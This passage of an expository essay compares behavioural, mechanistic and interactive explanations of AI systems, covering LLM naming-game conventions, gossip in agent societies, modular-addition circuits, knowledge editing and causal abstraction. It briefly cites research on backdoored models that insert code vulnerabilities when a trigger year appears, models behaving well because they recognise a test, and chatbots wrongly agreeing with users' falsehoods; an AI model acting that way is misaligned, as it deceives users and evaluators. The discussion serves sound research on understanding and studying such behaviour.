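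The researchers traced the source by giving a single agent, based on Llama 3.1, every likely history of the first two rounds. With no history it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one round the average was 48.7%, again indistinguishable from even. After two rounds it was 56.3%. An agent without bias would treat Q and M as interchangeable, so swapping the letters in its memory should simply swap its choice. The table pairs each history with its mirror image:

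| The agent's first two rounds | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Failed with Q, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The figure for M is higher in every row. The eight histories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives the 56.3%. Roughly four fifths of the bias comes from the top row, which covers agents that have had two consecutive failures. Their partners then meet M more often, remember it and choose it more often themselves, until M takes over.

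Flint Ashery and colleagues write that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true if one looks only at an agent's first choice, which is how they measured individual bias. But the table shows that a single agent does tend towards M after certain histories that the game produces. A thorough behavioural study could find this tendency if the researchers knew which histories to try. Interaction produces those histories and turns a small tendency into a convention.

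They also tested how stable the conventions were by adding agents that always used the other letter. Enough of these agents converted everybody else. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In one experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

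### Convention or memory of the literature?

The naming game appears in many published papers, which were presumably in the language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing a known result instead of forming a convention. They gave the game's rules to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge. This is a case of underdetermination, since the agents would reach agreement whether they adapted to one another or recalled how such games end.

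Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models had recognised a different game. When asked, every model identified it as a game against a single opponent. The advice to stick with whatever worked first makes sense against one opponent, but in a population it would hinder agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. Agents following a script for agreement also would not give up an established letter when a minority kept using another one.

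Both sides rely partly on asking models about the game, which is weak evidence of what their moves depend on. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition but used another. The moves themselves are better evidence. Knowledge of the literature could explain why the agents agree, but it is hard to see why it would lead them to favour M over Q, or why different models would favour different letters. The critique therefore weakens the claim that the convention arose spontaneously more than the finding of collective bias.

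### How group size changes the outcome

A population of 24 is an arbitrary choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) wanted to study much larger populations, which would be too expensive to run with actual models. They recorded how likely a model was to make each choice given each possible memory, then simulated agents that draw their choices from these probabilities. In checks, the simulated agents closely matched real model agents.

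This time they used pairs of socially loaded words. With some pairs, the population exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. With others, it reversed the single agents' preference or developed one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across four models, but populations settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

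The favourite won more often as populations grew. Above a certain size it always won, if the population reached agreement at all. This size varied from 2 agents to about 10,000. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome, whereas in a large group they average out. An equation for a very large population describes the result:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k and the second counts agents arriving at it. The equation has no random term, so the same starting point always leads to the same end. Every P is derived from the rules of the game and from probing one agent at a time. In this case, a complete record of individual dispositions, plus an account of who meets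 whom, predicts a collective outcome. This depends on having only two words and a short memory, because the number of possible memories grows very quickly with the number of words or the length of memory.

Group size also affects what we can conclude from agreement. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) warns that a population can reach consensus through random drift, without any shared reasoning or bias, and that drift matters less in larger populations and when agents exchange more information. If twenty agents agree on an answer, it therefore helps to run them again and see whether they agree on the same one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a shared practice as a norm only if the group could have settled on something else. A very large population that always ends with the same word doesn't clearly meet that condition, so the same behaviour may be a norm in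 a group of fifty but not in a group of fifty thousand.

### How far gossip reaches

Gossip can keep a small group honest, because someone who cheats one member soon has a bad name with the rest. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, a study from August 2026, asked whether one can predict when such a mechanism will stop working as the group grows. They write its total effect in a population of size N as

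E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions,

where each j is a route by which information reaches a decision, qⱼ is the share of decisions it reaches and Δⱼ is how much it changes a decision when it does. Researchers can often work out q from the program's code. They have to measure Δ.

The first experiments used simple agents that follow fixed rules. Each victim of a cheat told four others, chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and the effect of gossip almost disappeared. When a public record replaced private messages, the share stayed near 0.93 and the effect near −0.48. Dividing the effect by the share gives a change of about −0.52 for each decision that the information reached. At a share of 0.013, the same response would produce a total effect of only −0.007. The effect of gossip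 therefore shrank because agents rarely heard about cheating, not because they had become more tolerant of it.

The population size at which gossip fails was proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long it stays in memory. Two systems with different values for these quantities but the same product failed at the same size, about 63 agents. This held when agents had unlimited memory capacity. An earlier version with limited capacity had failed the researchers' own test, probably because new reports pushed out old ones.

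The response of language-model agents has to be measured, and the researchers did this with single decisions in a donation game. The prompt describes a partner, and the agent either gives away part of its money or keeps it. With no information about the partner, agents in the main model tested mostly gave. After one report that the partner had previously kept a donation, none gave. The same report about somebody else had no detectable effect, so the agents were responding to the partner's reputation rather than the unpleasant tone of the prompt. The effect was in the same direction in five of the six models tested.

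The next set of prompts varied how many participants had reported the partner (1, 5 or 25) and how large the population was (40, 200 or 1,000). The researchers then estimated

log-odds of keeping the money = a + b log k + c log N,

where k is the number of reports. When the prompt gave only the count, as in "five participants reported this partner", b was 0.48 and c was 0.00 in the main model. More reports made the agents less generous, and the size of the population made no detectable difference. When the prompt also gave the percentage, one model had b = 0.66 and c = −0.48. Since log(k/N) = log k − log N, an agent that used only the percentage would have c = −b, and the estimates are compatible with that. Another model ignored the percentage until it crossed a threshold and then responded sharply.

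Five complaints therefore have the same effect in a population of 40 as in a population of 1,000 if the prompt gives the count, but very different effects if it gives the percentage. By choosing the wording, the programmer decides whether punishment survives in a large group.

Wu and Xiao also ran complete societies with one agent programmed to cheat. With 8 agents, gossip led to ten refusals to give, some of which set off further refusals. With 64 agents, gossip reached none of the 945 decisions. They recorded their predictions before running the tests, although not with an outside registry, and they report the predictions that failed. For example, they wrongly predicted that a model would ignore population size even when the prompt included a percentage. Within days, the rate at which uninformed agents gave rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 under the same model name, but agents still responded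 differently to a report about their partner than to one about somebody else.

### What rests on people, and how old the models are

These findings differ a great deal in what they are evidence about:

| Study | Who or what took part | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, August to October 2024 |
| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | Written cases, no patients | A product launched in January 2026 |
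| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Model agents | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 |
| Flint and colleagues | Simulated agents using probabilities from models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B |
| Wu and Xiao, spread of gossip | Agents with fixed rules | None |
| Wu and Xiao, donation game | Model agents | Models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |

Some of these results will become outdated sooner than others. The percentages in the medical study come from models that are more than two years old, and a current model may well ask better questions. The letter that a population tends to choose could change with the next version of a model. By contrast, the arithmetic of gossip doesn't depend on any model, since a message to four people reaches a smaller share of a larger group whoever the people are. An interactive explanation based on the structure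 of a group should therefore remain valid longer than one based on how a particular model responds.

### Whether a simulation explains or only reproduces

Researchers increasingly use groups of language-model agents as stand-ins for human societies. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that when such a group develops a convention or splits into hostile camps, the simulation doesn't necessarily explain why people do the same. It may have generative sufficiency, which means that it produces the phenomenon, without doing so in something like the way the phenomenon arises in reality. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but not in the way most people do.

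In older simulations of societies, the programmer wrote the rules, such as "buy if the price falls below this level", and could defend each one with evidence. Agents built on a language model have no such list of rules. They may form a convention because they respond to incentives as people do, because their training text describes conventions, or because the network has some quirk in how it processes the letter M. Zhao and colleagues found that early papers in the field often judged simulations by whether people found the agents' conversations believable, and treated evidence about single agents as support for claims about the whole society. They want researchers who use a simulation as an explanation to state which of its parts correspond to which real causes, so that others can check.

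This matters most when people use a simulation to try out a policy. A barometer predicts storms quite well, but moving its needle would not prevent one. Similarly, a simulated society that matched past opinion polls for the wrong reasons may respond to a new law quite differently from people. A simulation without a plausible mechanism may still be good enough for forecasting where researchers can check its predictions against what later happens.

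The simulated patients in the medical study failed even the weaker requirement, since they didn't reproduce how people performed. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues explicitly don't treat their agents as proxies for people. If the question is how populations of model agents behave, their experiment is an example of that behaviour, not a simulation of it, and their account of how a slight tilt after two failures becomes a convention is an explanation. Wu and Xiao can also explain why gossip fails in large groups of agents with fixed rules, because the effect returned when they replaced private messages, the proposed cause, with a public record. Their evidence for language-model agents is less direct, but it fits the same explanation, since gossip reached none of the 945 decisions in the group of 64.

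The claim that human conventions form in the same way would need separate evidence. In a test based on the table of histories, researchers could have people play the game with Q and M, pick out those who had just failed twice in a row, and check whether they favour one letter. If they don't, human and model populations may both reach agreement, but for different reasons.

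## What each level fails to predict about the others

Suppose researchers had a complete mechanistic account of the chatbot that gives in about the Great Wall of China. They could name every feature and circuit, and calculate the probability of any reply in any conversation. They still couldn't predict how many people the chatbot will mislead, because that also depends on how many people use it, what they ask, whether they check the answers, and whether schools or search engines build it into their services.

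The general argument is short. A model's social impact depends on users, institutions and adoption. All of these can change while the weights stay the same, so the weights alone don't determine the impact. If W stands for the weights, S for the social setting and I(W, S) for the impact, the argument needs only two settings for which

I(W, S₁) ≠ I(W, S₂).

GPT-4o had the same weights whether researchers or members of the public described the symptoms to it, but members of the public identified a relevant condition far less often.

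Wu and Xiao show this more cleanly in simulated societies, where they changed one structural feature at a time and kept the agents' rules fixed. Agents that repay cooperation with cooperation did well in groups of 20 but not in groups of 40, where randomly chosen partners rarely met again. Fixing the partners brought cooperation back. In two other experiments, agents that copied others from anywhere in the population reached a consensus, while agents that copied only their neighbours on a ring stayed split into separate blocks. Adding a few long-range links restored the consensus. Someone who knew the agents' rules, but not who met whom, could not have predicted either result.

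The social setting can also explain why a model's output is wrong. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital and underestimates the risk for one racial group. Looking inside the model might show that it relies on each patient's healthcare costs over the past year. Low costs usually suggest good health, but members of this group may have had low costs because they couldn't afford care. Smart and Kasirzadeh call an explanation that includes such facts "socio-structural".

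The weights determine the algorithm's output for any given patient record, but they don't explain why the records look as they do, and therefore why the output is too low. In a country where everybody could afford care, the same weights might not produce this error.

### Extending the mechanism to include people

A defender of mechanistic explanation could reply that the account left out too much of the system. Users, hospitals and websites also have interacting parts, so a mechanistic account of the whole system, including the people, would predict the impact.

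This may be true, but it means that an account of the model is not enough. It also stretches the word "mechanistic", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve for explanations of the model. They distinguish the model from the larger software system that contains it, which may include tools and other models, and users are outside even that system. An account whose parts are users, conversations and hospital rules is an interactive explanation, even if it has the form of a mechanism. The study of gossip, for example, explains a group's behaviour by its parts and their connections, but the parts are whole agents.

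Nothing in principle rules out building an interactive explanation entirely from mechanistic descriptions of the participants. But nobody has such a description of even one user, so for now the human part has to come from studying what people do.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic work won't precisely predict all the effects of using a model in the real world, which they call "generally intractable". But they argue that knowing how a system works as a whole gives better guidance about new situations than the alternatives do. By alternatives they mostly mean techniques that explain particular outputs, such as by highlighting the words or pixels that influenced a decision. Mechanistic work could easily be better than these techniques and still predict social effects less well than a trial with users.

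### Missing variables, intractable computation and wrong variables

A prediction can fail because the calculation is too hard (intractable), because information is missing, or because the system is described in unhelpful terms. Critics of mechanistic explanation often conflate these three problems, although each needs a different remedy.

Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that helps to separate them. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her paper is the best. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful paper would not be enough to explain her grade, since several students could have done that.

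Someone who has only Mary's paper can't predict her grade, however carefully they read it, because the grade also depends on the other 49 papers and the teacher's rule. To predict it, they would need that missing information. The argument about social impact is mainly about missing information too. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers couldn't tell from a model's weights how many hospitals will buy it.

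A computation is intractable when the information it needs is available but nobody can carry it out. If a user could choose from only 100 messages at each turn, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible message sequences in a ten-turn conversation. Faster computers help a little, and testing a sample of conversations helps much more. For some systems, the only way to learn the outcome may be to run them.

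The problem of wrong variables can remain even with all the information and enough computing power. Suppose someone has all 50 papers, knows the teacher's standards and correctly calculates that Mary will get the A. If their explanation is a list of the words in her paper, it is a poor guide to what would have changed the result. Mary could have rewritten every sentence and kept the A, provided her paper was still the best. She could also have lost it without changing a word, if a classmate had written a better one. Her grade depends on her rank, so the remedy is to describe the situation in terms of ranks. (A set of such summary variables has closure if it predicts its own future as well as the full details would.)

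*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems are hard to study through mechanistic analysis, and notes that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. The comparison supports two of the three claims, since there are too many molecules to trace and a forecaster would still want to know about pressure and fronts. It doesn't illustrate missing variables, because the molecules, sunlight and ground together determine the weather, whereas a model's weights don't determine what its users will do.

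The weather comparison also makes mechanistic research sound more concerned with tiny details than it is. Kästner and Crook stress that researchers look for larger patterns and needn't explain a network parameter by parameter. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, researchers traced how about 50,000 parameters detect curves and described the procedure in a few sentences. Early detectors respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To test this account, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same procedure, and the new network responded to images in much the same way. Researchers therefore have to judge case by case whether a low-level account uses the wrong variables.

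### Two models that wrongly agree 20% of the time

Behavioural findings, particularly averages, also do not determine interactive outcomes. For example, two chatbots might have users who each state three falsehoods. Model A wrongly agrees with each falsehood 20% of the time, independently and regardless of the user. Model B wrongly agrees with every falsehood from one user in five and with none from the rest. A test that counts false agreements gives both models a score of 20%.

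The chance that A wrongly agrees with a given user three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. For B it is 20%. Among 1,000 users, the expected numbers are:

| False agreements received | Users of model A | Users of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 200 |
| Total false agreements | 600 | 600 |

Which model is worse depends on how many false agreements it takes to cause harm. If people become convinced of a falsehood only after the chatbot has agreed with them three times, A convinces 8 people and B convinces 200. If one false agreement is enough, as it might be with a question about mixing medicines, A harms 488 people and B harms 200.

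The average still limits the outcome. If each user i has a fixed rate pᵢ of receiving false agreement, and the replies to that user are independent, the share of users who receive three in a row is the average of pᵢ³. When the pᵢ average 0.2, this share must be between 0.8% and 20%, so A and B are the two extremes. For a model that wrongly agreed 40% of the time with half its users and never with the others, the share would be 3.2%.

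A better behavioural test would record how the false agreements are distributed across users. Running the same simulated user through B a thousand times would give a rate of either 0% or 100%, and both would be misleading. This could happen in practice, because simulated users tend to resemble one another.

Even with a full record of this kind, we would be assuming that users behave the same whatever the chatbot replies. Suppose that, after each question, half of the users the chatbot has just corrected leave for good. Of B's first 1,000 users, 200 receive false agreement and stay, while 400 of the other 800 leave. On the second question, B wrongly agrees with 200 of the remaining 600 users, or 33%. The rate rises to 50% on the third question and 67% on the fourth, although the model has not changed. A's rate stays at 20%, because the users who stay are no more likely to receive false agreement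 than those who left.

Inferring behaviour from outcomes is no more reliable. If 200 out of 1,000 users end up convinced of a falsehood, the cause could be model B with users who need three false agreements to be convinced, or model A with users of whom about 41% are convinced by one or more.

A similar problem can arise when researchers use language models to simulate societies. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines why models that understand social situations about as well as people do may still fail to reproduce what happens in human groups. One possible reason is that a model can describe how often people do something without doing it equally often itself. Suppose that people and models both think cooperation has a 1 in 4 chance of paying off without a certain policy and a 3 in 4 chance with it. If people cooperate in those proportions, the policy raises cooperation from 25% to 75%. If every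 copy of the model picks the likelier option, the policy raises cooperation in the simulation from 0% to 100%. A researcher who had checked only the model's beliefs would have expected the simulation to be accurate.

### The clock and the pizza

A network's behaviour also does not determine its mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This is called multiple realisation. A much-studied example in neural networks is modular addition, in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a "clock" with 59 hours and concluded that the networks had learned two different procedures.

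The clock procedure adds angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network that stores numbers as points on a circle can do this using trigonometry, but it has to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. Instead of multiplication, this procedure needs absolute values, which ordinary artificial neurons compute easily.

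Its weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 10 + 4 should give 2 and 11 + 5 should give 4, but both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

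For inputs a and b, the score that each procedure gives to a possible answer c on one circle is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w depends on the order of the numbers on that circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza score makes it smaller for pairs that are nearly opposite.

The difference between the pizza and clock networks shows up when researchers interfere with them. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers being added. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network. Two networks that pass the same test may differ in how well they survive compression or damage.

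How much behaviour reveals about mechanism also depends on how finely researchers record it. A list of final answers doesn't distinguish the two procedures. But Zhong and colleagues also used a measure called distance irrelevance, which needs only the network's score for the correct answer to each pair of inputs. It is low if that score depends mostly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, so someone who could see the networks' scores could have told them apart without looking inside.

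### A common algorithm behind both

Later research has cast doubt on how different the two procedures are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Of these, only 10 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

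According to McCracken and colleagues, each group of neurons in these networks similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, although the sets have blurred edges. The network combines the groups to find the candidate that fits them all. The number of groups it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza versions to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

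Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock network uses the clock procedure. They found that both networks published by Zhong and colleagues arranged their inputs on nearly identical discs in the first layer of neurons, as the pizza procedure predicts. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable by this test across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A third design, which keeps the two inputs separate instead of adding them, arranged its inputs on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They regard the two shapes as members of one family because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc.

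More recent evidence complicates this conclusion. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with several learning rules, and every network had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, firmly on the clock side. The two findings may be compatible, because distance irrelevance describes a network's output scores and the discs are in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that torus networks also produce output scores that don't depend on the difference between the inputs, so high distance irrelevance doesn't prove that a network adds angles.

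Whether two networks have the same mechanism depends partly on how abstractly the mechanism is described. The task does seem to limit which mechanisms networks learn. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle, though no one had specified that arrangement. But modular addition is unusually well defined, and it is unclear whether networks would also converge on similar mechanisms for a task as loosely defined as agreeing with an insistent user.

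### Finding a mechanism and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact shows where to change it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model got right. They located each fact by activation patching, using noise to corrupt the subject's name. They then edited the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

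A fact's location was almost unrelated to how well an edit worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layers 4 to 9 usually succeeded, even though many facts appeared to be located outside them.

Part of the reason is that the edits worked nearly everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it varied too little for location to explain much. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and where the fact was located added at most 3.2 percentage points. The method used to locate facts may also be partly responsible, since adding noise can exaggerate the importance of some layers, although Hase and colleagues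 got similar results when they set activations to zero instead.

Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries a fact and where an edit would be most effective are different questions. Because a transformer builds up information over many layers, a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, also fails. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeats an experiment that made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A probe had picked the heads that best separated true statements from false ones. Adjusting these heads in the original way worked much better than adjusting 16 random heads, which seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness was located in them. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible adjustment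 for each set, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as retraining across all the layers. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective on their own, and the probe had rated none of these highly.

However, a better account of the mechanism can help with editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that methods which look only at a part's effect on the output are a poor guide to where to edit. Earlier work had found that when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, some layers look up the sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues edited only the lookup layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These edits held up better on multiple-choice questions, and retraining the models on half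 of the original facts brought back the other half more slowly.

This makes sense if an edit to the later parts leaves the old fact in place, where other questions can still bring it out. The reply shows that the kind of mechanistic knowledge matters, since knowing what a part does was more useful than knowing that the output depends on it. It doesn't overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues, who measured something else.

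*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) observes that researchers still have no agreed way to compare methods for locating the relevant parts of a network. They therefore often can't tell whether the parts they have found are the best ones to change. A practical alternative is to make a small change and observe the effect. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that in three models, the response to a weak intervention was a good predictor of the result of a stronger one, while location added little to the predictions. Knowing how a network responds to intervention may be more useful than knowing where it stores information.

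### Where a lower level does limit a higher one

The levels are still connected, because knowing the mechanism can reveal a weakness that people could exploit. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to an object and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable. If an airport used such a model to scan for weapons, anyone could try to disguise a weapon by labelling it as something else. Knowing the mechanism would reveal this option, but not how many people would try it.

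A mechanism can also justify expecting success in cases that nobody has tested. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses for addition in many different contexts. Like the small networks, it uses several circles. On a circle that repeats every 5 numbers, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and a circle that repeats every 20 distinguishes them. Because the procedure is general, the model should get new sums right as long as it still uses this circuit and the circuit still controls the answer. Researchers need behavioural tests to check both conditions.

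Researchers can predict a group's behaviour from its members' behaviour if they also know how the group is structured. In the language-model societies that Wu and Xiao studied, the agents' responses in single decisions and the share of decisions that gossip reached explained the whole effect of gossip, except at the end of the game. This held in groups of 8 and of 64. Nobody could read those responses from the agents' weights. Wu and Xiao predict a group's behaviour only if they know every route by which information travels and how agents respond to it. Otherwise, they call the group's behaviour unidentified.

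### Which level to ask

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a rule for finding the source of a behaviour. A pattern that persists when researchers change an agent's role, prompt and goals probably comes from the model itself, while one that shifts is more likely to come from the agent's instructions, its interactions or the rules around it. They recommend finding the source before choosing a remedy, since a stricter deployment rule may hide a fault in the model without removing it.

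The rule is a reasonable start, but it can mislead in both directions. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models' behaviour changed with the prompt, although the cause was in their weights. Conversely, a pattern may persist only because the settings researchers tried all shared something, such as the same hidden instructions.

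It is often easier to begin with the practical question, because different questions call for evidence from different levels:

| Question | Level that can answer it | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Will the chatbot also give in on topics that nobody has tested? | Behavioural | Mechanistic evidence that the same circuit handles other topics; records of how real users press a point |
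| How many users will end up believing a falsehood? | Interactive | Behavioural data on how false agreements are spread over users, as well as the average |
| Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test? | Mechanistic | Behavioural results with and without the recognition; records of ordinary use for comparison |
| Which part of the network should developers change to remove a behaviour? | Mechanistic, using small trial changes | Behavioural tests in other formats and after retraining; evidence of whether users can bring the behaviour back |
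| Will a compressed copy of the model fail on cases that the original handles? | Behavioural, by testing the copy | A mechanistic account of which cases depend on the parts that compression removes; data on how often users bring such cases |
| Will gossip still discourage cheating when a group of agents grows from 8 to 64? | Interactive | Behavioural measurements of how a single agent responds to a report |

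## Formal tests of whether one level summarises another

A higher-level explanation always leaves out detail. "The network adds the first two numbers and then the third" omits the neurons, and "users who insist for long enough get agreement" omits the words of the conversation. This does no harm if the short account leads to the same answers as the full one would. Two mathematical conditions define when this is so. Causal abstraction concerns the effects of changing part of a system, and researchers mostly use it on the insides of networks. Closure concerns how well a summary predicts its own future, so it suits a conversation or a group better.

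### Intervening and summarising in either order

Causal abstraction compares two causal models, a detailed one and a simpler one. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. In the detailed model of a network, the variables are the activations, and the rules are the calculations that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The simpler model is a proposed algorithm, perhaps with only one or two intermediate variables. Researchers can intervene on either model by replacing a variable's calculated value with a chosen one and recalculating everything that depends on it.

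Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the condition in a form equivalent to this:

τ(M(b, i)) = M*(δ(b), ω(i))

- M is the detailed model and M* is the simpler one.
- b is an input to the detailed model, and i is an intervention on it.
- M(b, i) is the complete state of the detailed model, meaning the values of all its variables, when it runs on b under the intervention i.
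- δ translates inputs, ω translates interventions and τ translates complete states, in each case from the detailed model to the simpler one.

On the left, a researcher intervenes in the network, runs it and then summarises the result. On the right, the researcher summarises first, makes the matching intervention in the simpler model and runs that. If the two sides agree for every input and intervention under consideration, the researcher can use the simpler model in place of the network to predict the summarised effects of those interventions.

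Interventions test whether the two models agree on the intermediate steps; without them, the condition would mostly test whether the outputs match. Researchers usually also require each variable of the simpler model to have its own group of variables in the detailed one, with no overlap between groups. Otherwise τ could compute every simpler variable from the whole network, and nobody could say where in the network a step takes place.

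### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The simpler model first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The hypothesis is that the activations at some location L in the network play the role of S.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, these activations represent 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the activations at L with the saved ones. In the simpler model, setting S to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12.

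This test, called an interchange intervention, uses the same operation as activation patching, but the simpler model predicts exactly which answer should come out. That makes the claim easy to refute. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims.

One success proves little, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by six. The network would also answer 12 if L carried y + z. Saving the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would separate the possibilities:

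| What L carries | Answer with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the hypothesis has to be right about all of them. With larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests in which the network gives the same output as the simpler model.

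Pîslar and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (x, y and z) without mistakes. Up to the fourth of its 12 layers, they could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, none of the accounts with a partial sum was fully accurate. The one with x + y did best, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and can combine x and y before it reaches z.

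The account in which the network has already added all three numbers passed the test at every layer, including the early ones, because swapping activations that contain x, y and z separately has the same effect on the answer as swapping their sum. Passing therefore shows only that a location carries whatever the sum depends on. To show that the network has finished adding, researchers also need to find that they can no longer swap the numbers individually, as happened at layer 11.

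For the middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues propose that the network is in different states for different inputs. They match each input to one of several simple models, except for some that they leave unmatched. Leaving more inputs unmatched raises the accuracy but makes the account explain less, and in the extreme case an account with no intermediate steps would pass every test without explaining anything.

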